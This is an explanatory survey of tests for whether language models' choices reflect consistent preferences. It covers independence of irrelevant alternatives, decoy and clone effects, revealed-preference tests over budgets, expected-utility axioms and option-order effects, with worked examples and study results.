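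The test covered nine combinations of subject and personal priorities, with 15 answers to every question. For five of the models, a single set of values did not fit any of the nine combinations, and for Qwen 3.6 27B it did not fit four of them. The remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the average listed price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. The hotel figures aren't directly comparable with the others because there were only three hotel rooms, so the fit had three values to adjust instead of about 20.

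A large error can come from noisy answers rather than inconsistent values. Qwen's error on apartments averaged $65 a month, more than for Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.5, but its answers varied so much that noise could explain it. Claude's error was only $38, but its answers varied little enough to show a real inconsistency.

Ford and colleagues also compared the two kinds of question pair by pair. The answers differed by more than sampling error in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13%. Inconsistent prices therefore seldom changed which offer looked better, but they would matter to software that uses the amounts to negotiate or to weigh one feature against another.

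In a separate check, Ford and colleagues divided a change in flight time or apartment size into a series of smaller changes, added up the model's prices for each, and compared the total with its direct price for the whole change. For GPT-OSS 120B, the two differed by an average of 8% of the listed price with two steps and 36% with 16 steps. All six models showed a larger difference with 16 steps than with two, although there were only four such series. Rounding might be partly responsible, since a model that prices every small improvement at $10 will price 16 of them at $160, however small they are.

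Some of the conflict might disappear if the test didn't assume that a dollar matters equally at every price. Someone on a tight budget may care more about a $100 increase when the rent is already high. The two kinds of question also give the model different information, because a listed price can suggest how good a hotel room is, and the question about a single room doesn't include a price.

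## Does adding an option change the choice between two others?

Adding an option to a menu usually changes how strongly a language model favours one of the original options over another. Less often, it changes which of them the model picks. Either change is a problem for a tester who uses a ranking built from pairs to predict choices from longer menus.

### Luce's rule

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option i has a fixed positive strength v(i), and that a chooser picks it from a menu S with probability

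P(i from S) = v(i) / Σ v(j),

where the sum runs over all the options in S. Suppose the art studio has a strength of 3, the bike path 2 and the climbing wall 1. A model that follows Luce's rule picks the studio 60% of the time when offered only the studio and the path. With all three on the menu, it picks the studio 50% of the time, the path 33% and the wall 17%. The studio's share falls, but its odds against the path are 3 to 2 in both menus.

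The *odds form* of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires P(A)/P(B) to be the same in every menu that contains both A and B. It is stricter than the version stated in terms of preferences. If adding the wall raised the odds of choosing the studio over the path from 3:2 to 6:1, the model would still prefer the studio, but it would violate the odds form.

Researchers usually measure these changes as shifts in *log-odds*, ln(P(A)/P(B)), using units called nats. A shift of 0.2 nats multiplies the odds by 1.22, and a shift of 1 nat multiplies them by 2.72.

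Softmax has the same form as Luce's rule, with v(i) = exp(s(i)/τ), so within one prompt the odds of "A" against "B" depend only on the gap between their scores. A language model can still violate independence, because adding the wall to the menu changes the prompt, and the network computes every score from the whole prompt. If the scores for the studio and the path move from 2 and 1 to 2.3 and 0.8, the studio's odds against the path at temperature 1 rise from 2.7 to 4.5, even if the model never picks the wall.

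### Substitutes, decoys and compromises

The economist Gerard Debreu objected to Luce's rule in 1960 with an example that transport researchers now retell with buses. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| After, under Luce's rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
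| After, if the buses are substitutes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last row is more sensible, since adding a bus that differs only in colour shouldn't make anyone stop driving. It violates Luce's rule because the car's odds against the red bus have doubled, but a mixture of rankings can produce it. The commuter might rank both buses above the car on half of all days and below it on the other half, with each bus equally likely to rank above the other.

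If choices come from a mixture of rankings, adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing an existing one. This condition is called *regularity*. It holds because a ranking that puts the car first among three options also puts it first when one of the others is removed. A violation of regularity is much stronger evidence against stable preferences than a change in the odds between two existing options.

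In experiments on people, a third option has shifted choices in several ways. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a $100 printer that prints 10 pages a minute and a $200 printer that prints 20.

- **Similarity effect:** a $205 printer that prints 21 pages a minute takes most of its share from the $200 printer, which it resembles.
- **Attraction effect:** a $220 printer that prints 18 pages a minute is worse than the $200 printer in both respects, but it is faster than the $100 one. Few shoppers buy it, yet its presence leads more of them to choose the $200 printer. The added printer is a *decoy*.
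- **Compromise effect:** a $300 printer that prints 30 pages a minute turns the $200 printer into the middle option, and more shoppers choose it.

The similarity effect is compatible with regularity. The other two violate it whenever the $200 printer's probability rises.

### Adding labels to a classifier

One of the most careful tests of the odds form is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to Jev, a typed decision model that returns a probability for each listed option. Jev labeled customer messages to a bank, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories. Every text had a correct label, so the study tested classification, not values. Unstable odds here mean that Jev's confidence depends on the list of labels, but they don't show that a model's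 preferences between outcomes would be equally unstable.

For each text, Rajput and colleagues asked Jev to choose between A, the correct label, and B, the wrong label it had rated most likely. They then added a third label and compared the log-odds, balancing the order of the labels. They measured shifts only on the 647 texts for which Jev had given A and B at least 5% of the probability each.

Jev's answers vary between identical calls, which would make the odds appear to shift even if the third label had no effect. To correct for this, they repeated the calls for each set of labels and calculated

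y = ΔL² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2,

where ΔL is the observed shift in log-odds, and n₃ and n₂ are the differences between repeats with three labels and with two. If the noise in each call is independent, the average of y equals the average squared shift that the third label really causes. Its square root gives a typical shift.

| Added label | Typical shift, in nats | Average movement towards the correct label |
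|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 | 0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | 0.03 |
| Label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | 0.01 |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36 |

These figures cover the bank and assistant messages. The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and all the shifts were statistically significant. The last column is much smaller than the middle one for most labels because the odds moved towards the correct label on some texts and away from it on others.

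The unrelated news topics give the clearest evidence against a fixed set of strengths. They received at most 0.1% of the probability, so A and B still shared at least 99.9%. If A and B start at 50% each and the odds between them shift by 0.2 nats, one rises to about 55%. That violates regularity, so no mixture of rankings can explain it. Rajput and colleagues left a direct test of regularity for later work, but their figures imply violations on at least some texts.

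Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, which is a similarity effect. The results contradict the opposite hypothesis, that such a label would make the wrong answer more attractive. This is only weak evidence about decoys in general, because the added label resembled the wrong answer but was not a worse version of it, unlike the slower, more expensive printer, which is a worse version of another option.

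The shifts rarely changed Jev's first choice. Across all the bank messages, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed the choice in 5–6% of cases, compared with 1% when an identical call was repeated. Adding a paraphrase changed it in 15%, although some of these changes may have been from the wrong label to its paraphrase.

#### The clone test

The paraphrase of the wrong label works like the blue bus. Without it, the correct label had an average probability of 0.656 and the wrong label had 0.344. Under Luce's rule, the paraphrase has the same strength as the original wording, so the correct label should fall to 0.656/(0.656 + 0.344 + 0.344), or about 0.49. The psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of *elimination by aspects* instead predicts that the two wordings will split the wrong label's share and the correct label will stay at 0.656.

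| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Observed | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

The correct label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640 when the paraphrase was added, so Jev mostly treated the paraphrase as another name for the wrong label. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the probability the two wordings shared, rather than half, so Jev was still sensitive to how the label was worded.

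#### Longer lists and separate questions

The shifts grew steadily as Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list. When the added labels were unrelated, the typical shift rose from 0.26 nats with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. It reached 0.80 when they came from the same subject. A shift of 1 nat can turn a probability of 0.70 into 0.46 or 0.86, so a company that acts only when Jev gives a label a probability of at least 0.70 would need a new threshold for each list. Accuracy changed much less, falling from 85% to 81% with unrelated labels and to 84% with related ones.

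Asking a separate yes/no question about each label removed almost all of the dependence. Jev then judged each label without comparing it with the others, so adding a label could not change the existing scores. A separate check found that questions sent in the same call hardly affected each other. Even with 128 options, the ratio of the "yes" probabilities for A and B shifted by no more than 0.02 nats.

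However, judging each label separately and choosing the one with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than having Jev compare the labels directly. The gap was wider with 128 options, where accuracy was 69% against 85%. A likely reason is that several labels can seem to fit when judged alone. A message about a card that won't work might fit both "card not working" and "declined payment", and comparing the two helps to identify the difference that matters.

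Kev 4B, another decision model, has a similar trade-off built in. It scores each option separately and then divides by the total, so it nearly follows Luce's rule. Adding one label shifted its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, but a paraphrase of the wrong label took probability from the correct one, much as Luce's rule predicts. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list to 255 options with unrelated labels, Kev's accuracy on difficult texts fell from 75% to 58%, and Jev's from 73% to 63%.

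They also tested an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by listing the labels in its prompt and reading their probabilities, which is closer to how researchers elicit preferences. Adding one label shifted the odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, far more than for Jev. However, the model was right only 55% of the time when choosing between two labels on the difficult texts, so its odds may have reflected the wording of the labels more than any judgment about the text.

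A model's answers about values can show the same instability. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a question from the international World Values Survey about how important family is in a person's life. A model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7% when "not at all important" is also an option, but 75% and 15% when it isn't. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" would fall from 12 to 1 to 5 to 1, even though the model had given the removed option almost no probability.

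### Adding a worse investment

Portfolio choices test preferences more directly, because most pairs have no correct answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, published in July 2026, Buchanan and Foster measured how adding a worse third portfolio affected twelve models' odds between two others. If D is the resulting change in log-odds, the *independence index* is

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

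The score equals 1 if adding an option leaves the odds between the two others unchanged, and 0.5 if it changes those odds by a factor of three in either direction. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

When one of two portfolios had a higher return and less risk, each of the same models was more likely to choose it. Transitivity held in 86% of the tested groups of three for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in at least 95% for each of the others. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering is fairly stable but its strength of preference is not, and that this instability affects choices only near indifference. For example, a shift of 1.1 nats lowers a choice probability of 0.95 to 0.86, which leaves the preference intact, but lowers 0.60 to 0.33, which reverses it. The index treats both shifts alike, so it doesn't measure how often the added portfolio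 reversed a preference, and the evidence for a stable ordering comes from the tests on pairs.

The index also makes decisive models look less consistent. Buchanan and Foster estimated a scale for each model, which is the number of nats that one unit of utility, worth one percentage point of expected return, adds to the log-odds. We can convert each open-weight model's average score back into a shift in log-odds, then divide by the scale to express the shift in percentage points of expected return. The results are rough because they start from averages.

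| Model | Independence index | Shift in log-odds | Scale | Equivalent in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.48 | 1.8 points |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 0.63 | 2.6 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 6.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 3.0 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 3.6 points |
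| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 4.2 points |

Gemma 4 31B has the worst index but the smallest shift when measured in return. Llama 3.1 8B has the best index largely because its odds respond little to any feature of the portfolios. The index measures whether the choice probabilities changed. The last column is a better guide to how much a model's valuation changed, and it suggests that adding a worthless third portfolio had an effect equivalent to a few points of return in all seven models.

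For most of the proprietary models, the odds are estimates from sampled answers. Sampling error lowers the index because a difference in either direction counts against the model.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that these violations share a cause with position bias, since some models with the strongest bias also have low independence scores. But across the twelve models, the independence index correlates only weakly with their measure of position neutrality (about 0.24). Gemma 2 9B, for example, was among the most neutral between two identical portfolios but had one of the lowest independence scores.

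Training can reduce the violations. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to follow chosen utility functions, one nearly indifferent to risk and the other more averse to it. When they trained mainly on pairs, the two versions scored 0.36 and 0.59 on independence. When they also penalised changes in odds after adding a worse portfolio, the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80. So a model that has learned a utility function for pairs may need separate training to apply it consistently to menus of three.

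### Films, job applicants and printers

*Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini) on menus of films. Violation rates varied greatly between conditions.

| Condition | Violation rate across the four models |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Expansion (property β) | 4–6% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% |
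| Contraction (property α) | 37–65% |

Upadhyay concludes that models are much less consistent across menus of different sizes than across pairs. That is probably right, but the violation rates aren't directly comparable because random choice would produce a different rate on each test. Someone who picks a film from a long list, and then picks at random from a shorter list containing it, violates contraction half the time if the shorter list has two films and two thirds of the time if it has three. The models produced far fewer cycles on transitivity than the 25% expected by chance, but they did not do clearly better than chance on contraction. The low violation rate for property β is also weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because β applies only when two options tie for best.

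Reversals were far rarer in PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, which tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, on decisions such as routing support tickets and screening job applicants. For each of 250 combinations of case and prompt, the model chose between all ten pairs of five actions and from five menus of three actions. At temperature 0, adding a third action reversed a preference between two others in 37 of the 1,250 three-action menus. Job screening accounted for 15 of these reversals. In one case, the model preferred a phone interview to putting the applicant on hold, but it chose to hold when automatic rejection was also available. PrefGraph describes this as a compromise effect, since holding had become the middle option.

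Evidence for the attraction effect is mixed. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the models chose between job candidates, but an initial experiment with GPT-4 found no effect for mechanical engineers. With numerical qualifications, the effect was strongest when the favoured candidate was better than the decoy in every respect. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, and GPT-3.5 showed weaker ones. An added candidate with the most balanced qualifications became the compromise and drew choices away from the candidate that the decoy was supposed to help.

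A later experiment found neither effect in language models. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) compared 501 people with their "digital twins", language models each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Both groups chose among newly written descriptions of printers, televisions and phone plans. The decoy produced an attraction effect in the people but not in their twins. Adding an extreme option had no detectable effect on the people overall, but it made the twins less likely to choose the middle option.

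The new descriptions strengthen this experiment because a model can't have learned the expected answer from published examples. But even without a decoy, the twins chose the favoured product much more often than the people did, which left less room for a decoy to increase its share. The two studies also used different models and products, so they don't show whether newer models are less susceptible to decoys.

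### When should a new option change the choice?

Adding a near-duplicate of one option should change the odds between that option and the others. If a town official adds a second bike path that differs only in the colour of its signs, the model should split the first path's probability between the two and leave the studio's unchanged. Luce's rule would instead lower the studio's probability. Jev's response to paraphrases was therefore closer to what a user would want than Kev's, even though Kev came closer to satisfying independence. A tester who wants to count violations of independence as mistakes should first remove close substitutes.

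A new option can also change what the existing ones mean. If an employer's software lets a model choose only between holding an application and arranging a phone interview, holding is the only way to turn an applicant down. Once automatic rejection is available, holding may mean waiting for more information, which could be sensible for a borderline candidate. PrefGraph's reversal might reflect this change in meaning instead of a pull towards the middle. Similarly, a bank's "card not working" label covers fewer messages if "declined payment" is also listed, so some of Jev's shifts after similar labels appeared may have been reasonable.

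This explanation works only partly for the survey question about family. Without "not at all important", "not very important" becomes the lowest answer on the scale and might attract people with stronger views. But that doesn't obviously explain why "very important" lost nine percentage points, since the top of the scale did not change.

Other shifts are harder to justify. Adding a news topic to the menu gives almost no information about which of two banking labels fits a customer's message. Adding an inferior portfolio gives little information about the other two when the prompt already includes their return and risk. It might still affect a chooser who judges each return relative to the other options, but such a chooser doesn't have one fixed utility for each portfolio.

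To separate these explanations, a tester could describe the studio, the path and the wall in both prompts, but state in one that the wall is no longer available. If the model's choice between the studio and the path still changes, the cause is the wall's availability, not what the model learned from its description. The tester should compare these two prompts with each other, not with one that never mentions the wall, because even unavailable options can influence a choice. The hiring study found some evidence of this influence, though it was less consistent than the attraction effect.

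## Do choices over budgets and gambles fit a utility function?

A budget describes a large menu in one line. A model with $10 to spend on $1 apples and $2 pears can choose among 36 combinations of whole fruit, so one purchase shows which one it chose over the other 35. A tester can then change the prices in a new conversation and check whether one utility function explains both purchases. GPT-3.5 scored almost perfectly on a test of this kind in 2023, but its scores fell when the researchers wrote the same prices in a less familiar way. With gambles, models follow the rules of expected utility more closely when they reason first, although most of the evidence comes from easy questions.

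### What a purchase reveals

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and the model spends its $10 on two apples and four pears. In another conversation, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and it spends $10 on four apples and two pears. Each basket would have cost only $8 at the other prices. The first purchase therefore shows that the model prefers the basket with more pears, and the second shows that it prefers the one with more apples.

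This inference assumes that more fruit is always better. Otherwise, the model could be indifferent between the baskets, and indifference is consistent with any pattern of single picks. The assumption rules out indifference because an indifferent model would have done better to buy the other basket and spend the remaining $2 on more fruit.

For longer lists of purchases, let c(t,s) be the cost of basket s at the prices of purchase t. Basket t is *revealed preferred* to basket s if c(t,s) ≤ c(t,t), meaning the model could have afforded s when it bought t. The preference is strict if s was cheaper than t at those prices. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out every cycle of these preferences that includes at least one strict preference (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026).

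In 1967 the economist S. N. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains them all. This is also equivalent to finding a utility u(t) and a positive number λ(t) for each purchase such that, for every pair,

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × [c(t,s) − c(t,t)].

For the fruit, the two inequalities are u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1) and u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

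The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how close a set of purchases comes to fitting a utility function. The tester counts basket t as preferred to basket s only if c(t,s) ≤ e × c(t,t), and lowers e from 1 until no violation remains. In the example, each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. An index of 0.95 means some utility function ranks each purchase above every basket that was more than 5% cheaper. The index depends only on the worst cycle, so one bad purchase among 25 can lower it as much as ten bad purchases would.

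The index can also miss a violation. Suppose in the second conversation the model has $11 and buys four apples and three pears. This basket would have cost exactly $10 in the first conversation, so the contradiction disappears as soon as e drops below 1, and the index is 1 even though GARP fails. In *Revealed Rationality*, Isaiah Andrews proves that such exact ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the model always spends its whole budget. Ties can still occur if prices are rounded to the nearest dollar.

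### How often would random choices pass?

A high score means little if random purchases would also earn it. The *power* of a test is the chance that it detects a chooser who isn't maximising any utility function, and economists usually use random spending as the benchmark. With the two fruit budgets, a random purchase has a one in three chance of being cheaper at the other prices. A violation occurs only when this is true of both purchases, which happens one time in nine, so random spending passes 89% of the time.

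Adding budgets makes the test harder to pass, because each new purchase can conflict with any earlier one, and 25 budgets form 300 pairs. But the budgets must cross, so that each allows some baskets the other doesn't. If the tester raises the model's income and keeps the prices the same, no pair of purchases can violate GARP.

Adding goods makes random choices more likely to pass, whereas adding budgets makes them less likely to. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which random choices pass 82% of the time with two goods and about 95% with three. They also simulated ten budgets with price variation like that in real grocery data, and more than 90% of random choices passed once there were nine goods. A violation requires purchases that favour goods that are cheap in another budget, and random spending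 over many goods rarely favours those goods strongly.

A test with two goods therefore catches random spending well, but it is lenient in other ways. With two goods, any violation includes a direct contradiction between two purchases, like the one with the fruit, so the test can't find a model whose purchases agree in every pair but form a cycle of three. Using two goods also makes it easy for a model to pass by following a simple arithmetic rule.

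### GPT-3.5 divides 100 points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. They did this in four domains: two risky assets, money today or in a month, money for itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They ran each set of 25 tasks 100 times, which gave 10,000 allocations in total. They also gave the same tasks to people.

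| Average efficiency index | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard prompt | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard prompt | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, reworded prices | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the standard prompt, 81 to 95 of the 100 sets in each domain had no GARP violations. Chance can't explain this, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

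A fixed shortcut might. The standard prompt stated prices in the form "1 point = X units", so one point might buy three units of meat or one unit of tomatoes. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions equivalent to

αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ,

where x and y are the amounts of the two goods, α is the weight on the first, and a higher ρ makes the chooser more willing to substitute one for the other. In every domain, α was between 0.50 and 0.52 and ρ was between 0.46 and 0.52. If both equal 0.5, the best plan is to divide the points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt, giving 75 to meat and 25 to tomatoes. GPT-3.5 could have produced nearly all of its choices by copying that ratio, whatever the goods were. This would explain why it traded off meat and tomatoes in almost the same way as its own money and a stranger's.

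The reworded prompt gave the price of each good in points per unit and left the budgets unchanged. The average index fell in every domain, reaching 0.698 for sharing. People's scores also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar wording led the model to fall back on equal splits. That can't be the whole explanation, because always splitting the points equally satisfies GARP. The model must have switched between rules as the prices changed.

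Scores fell in another version, where the model picked from 11 listed points on each budget line. Some of the fall may come from the test itself, since a consistent chooser's favourite split might not be on the list. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference to the scores, although the share of invalid answers rose to 9.8%.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The sensitivity to wording is consistent with *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which describes the results of revealed-preference tests on language models as dependent on the prompt, model, version and domain.

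### Moral opinions under a budget

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the same theory to moral opinions. The "goods" were ratings from 0 to 5 of agreement with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to restrict people's autonomy for the good of society. In a typical round, the first rating counted double and the total had to be 12, so a model that agreed more strongly with the first statement had to agree less with others.

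More agreement isn't always better, so Seror varied which end of each scale counted as zero. Five statements allow 32 such arrangements, and Seror paired each with five sets of prices, for a total of 160 rounds. In each round, the model chose one of 100 combinations of ratings drawn at random from those that met the constraint.

Seror tested 39 models in October 2024. For each one, he created 1,000 sets of random choices from the menus the model had seen and calculated their efficiency indices. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random sets scored as high as it did. Seven models passed, including Claude 3 Sonnet, an early 2024 version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 1B. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed.

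The results support the conclusion that many models weren't choosing at random, which is weaker than Seror's claim that these seven behaved as if guided by approximately stable moral preferences. Five models, including Claude 3 Haiku and another version of GPT-4, scored below more than 95% of their random sets. Models seem to have departed from random choice in both directions, perhaps because some favoured extreme combinations, which make contradictions more severe. Oddly, a model with 1 billion parameters passed, while Llama 3.1 405B did worse than 88% of its random sets.

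The passing scores were 0.333 to 0.417, which would be very low for a shopper. Seror warns against taking them literally, because the 100 combinations often left out the one a consistent model would have chosen. Simulating a chooser with a fixed utility function on the same menus would show how high a score the design allows.

Seror also fitted a utility function to each of the seven models' choices and found ideal ratings near the middle of the scale, with similar weights on all five statements. Random choices would give roughly the same result, because the rounds covered both ends of every scale and treated the statements alike. The fitted functions so provide little evidence that the models hold moderate moral views.

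### Choices between gambles

Only the order of the utilities matters for choices between certain outcomes, but for gambles the size of the gaps between them matters too. In *expected utility theory*, the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model is indifferent between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays $30 with probability 0.7 and $10 otherwise. If we set the utility of $10 at 0 and of $30 at 1, the utility of $20 must be 0.7. A chooser who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent if the probability of winning $30 were 0.5.

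John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences over gambles fit this theory if they satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity. *Continuity* requires that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M. *Independence* requires that mixing the same third gamble into both options, with the same probability, leaves the preference unchanged. (This differs from independence of irrelevant alternatives, where the third option joins the menu and the first two stay as they were.)

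A model violates independence if it prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies u($3,000) > 0.8 × u($4,000), and the second implies the reverse.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four axioms on several families of models. Models that reasoned before answering complied more often, a result that held across families and sizes. The tests varied in how much they could reveal about preferences:

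- For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a changed answer as a failure, so an order effect would lower the score.
- For transitivity, they asked about groups of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent or telling a truth that costs one.
- For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and checked that the model switched only once.
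- For independence, they checked whether a preference survived when they mixed the same gamble into both options.

In the last two tests, the model was told to maximise its monetary gain, so it could pass by calculating averages correctly, without any preference of its own about risk. One of the independence questions offered a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so the first option was obviously better. The continuity test is misnamed, because no finite set of choices can violate continuity, as *Revealed Rationality* notes. Switching back and forth as the gamble improves is still inconsistent, because a better chance of the larger prize should never make a gamble less attractive.

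Later experiments in *Sparks of Rationality* didn't specify a goal. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B chose a gamble almost exactly when its average payoff exceeded the sure amount, which fits a utility function that rises in proportion to money. But the same model asked for less compensation to wait longer for a payment, and it named lower prices for selling objects than for buying them. When a prompt told it to act mildly afraid, it never gambled. Answers also didn't always match the reasoning before them. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3 8B reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but chose the $30.

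Attitudes to risk differed in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, all twelve models were risk-averse when they answered with a single letter. Reasoning may lead models to choose more by average payoff, but the two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

Even if choices fit expected utility well, they may reveal little about the utilities. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures the fit by applying the softmax formula to expected utilities, with a number α in place of 1/τ. The model picks the best option more reliably as α grows. In simulations, Helzner could estimate α well but could barely separate beliefs from utilities. For example, a model might send an insurance claim for investigation because it thinks fraud is likely, or because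 it thinks missing a fraud would be very costly. Adding choices with known probabilities should help, but at realistic sample sizes it narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1%.

A violation can also have more than one explanation. The $3,000 example is usually read as a failure of independence, but Helzner points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained choices of this kind without giving up independence. Levi instead dropped the assumption that a chooser can rank every pair of options.

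### Training on the violations

Andrews proposes using these tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. A developer would generate budget problems automatically, collect the model's purchases, and add a penalty of 1 minus the efficiency index to the training objective. The penalty for the fruit purchases would be 0.2. Nobody would have to label correct answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's purchases are with one another.

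*Revealed Rationality* describes similar penalties for probabilities and for investments with uncertain payoffs. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, someone who bets 50 cents against each at the model's odds gains five cents whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed gain per dollar staked, which is 0.05 here.

This approach has an advantage over a list of separate checks because, by Afriat's theorem, if the purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function explains them all. No further test of the same purchases could then show them to be inconsistent. The developer can also describe each budget in several ways and score the answers together, which would penalise failures like GPT-3.5's when the wording of the prices changed. Andrews recommends giving the model one role within each batch, since an economist and a biotechnology expert may reasonably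 choose differently.

Some evidence suggests that training of this kind can work, but it concerns predictions rather than purchases. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Kim and colleagues, who made language models' predictions less inconsistent by fine-tuning on a measure of self-consistency. For purchases, Andrews expects the penalty to be more useful in richer settings than the two-good tests of 2023, but simulations by Crawford and Tian suggest that adding goods alone would make it less useful. With 24 goods and ten budgets, 99.96% of random choices satisfied GARP, so even a model that spent at random would almost never be penalized.

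A model could also avoid the penalty by learning a trivial rule, such as spending half of every budget on each good. Andrews warns that coherence doesn't determine which objective a model pursues, and that developers still need other training signals and evaluations. In the sharing task, a model would have an efficiency index of 1 whether it always kept 99 of the 100 points or always gave 99 away.

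## How much do option order and answer format change the choice?

When a language model strongly prefers one option to another, swapping their order seldom changes its choice. When two options are close, swapping their order, rewording the question, or adding a "no preference" answer can each change the choice. These effects therefore cast much more doubt on claims about close options than on claims about the top and bottom of a ranking.

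### What swapping the order can and cannot do

Averaging over both orders stops a habit of picking the first option from favouring either one, but it hides how the model chose. Here are four ways a model might choose between the art studio and the bike path:

| Model | Picks the studio when it comes first | Picks the studio when it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the studio | 100% | 100% | 100% |
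| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans to the studio, but more to the first option | 95% | 27% | 61% |

A model that always picks the first option and one that picks at random both average 50% across the two orders. The difference matters to the town official, who could get either project from the first model by listing it first. A tester can tell the two models apart by reporting the results for each order separately.

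The last row uses the earlier logit example, in which the studio leads by 1 and the first position adds a bonus of 2. At temperature 1, the studio's average is still above 50%. At temperature 0, the model picks the first option every time, so the average falls to 50% and no longer shows the preference for the studio.

Swapping the order of two options usually changes their labels as well as their positions, because the first option is labelled "A". To find out whether the model favours the first position or the letter "A", the tester can put the option labelled "B" first in half of the prompts.

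### Do order effects express indifference?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* objected that the order of the options affected the answer more than the options themselves did in several of its comparisons. They concluded that the models' preferences were weak at best.

Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that a model forced to answer "A" or "B" expresses indifference by always picking "A". When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. They also found that averaging over the two orders made utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

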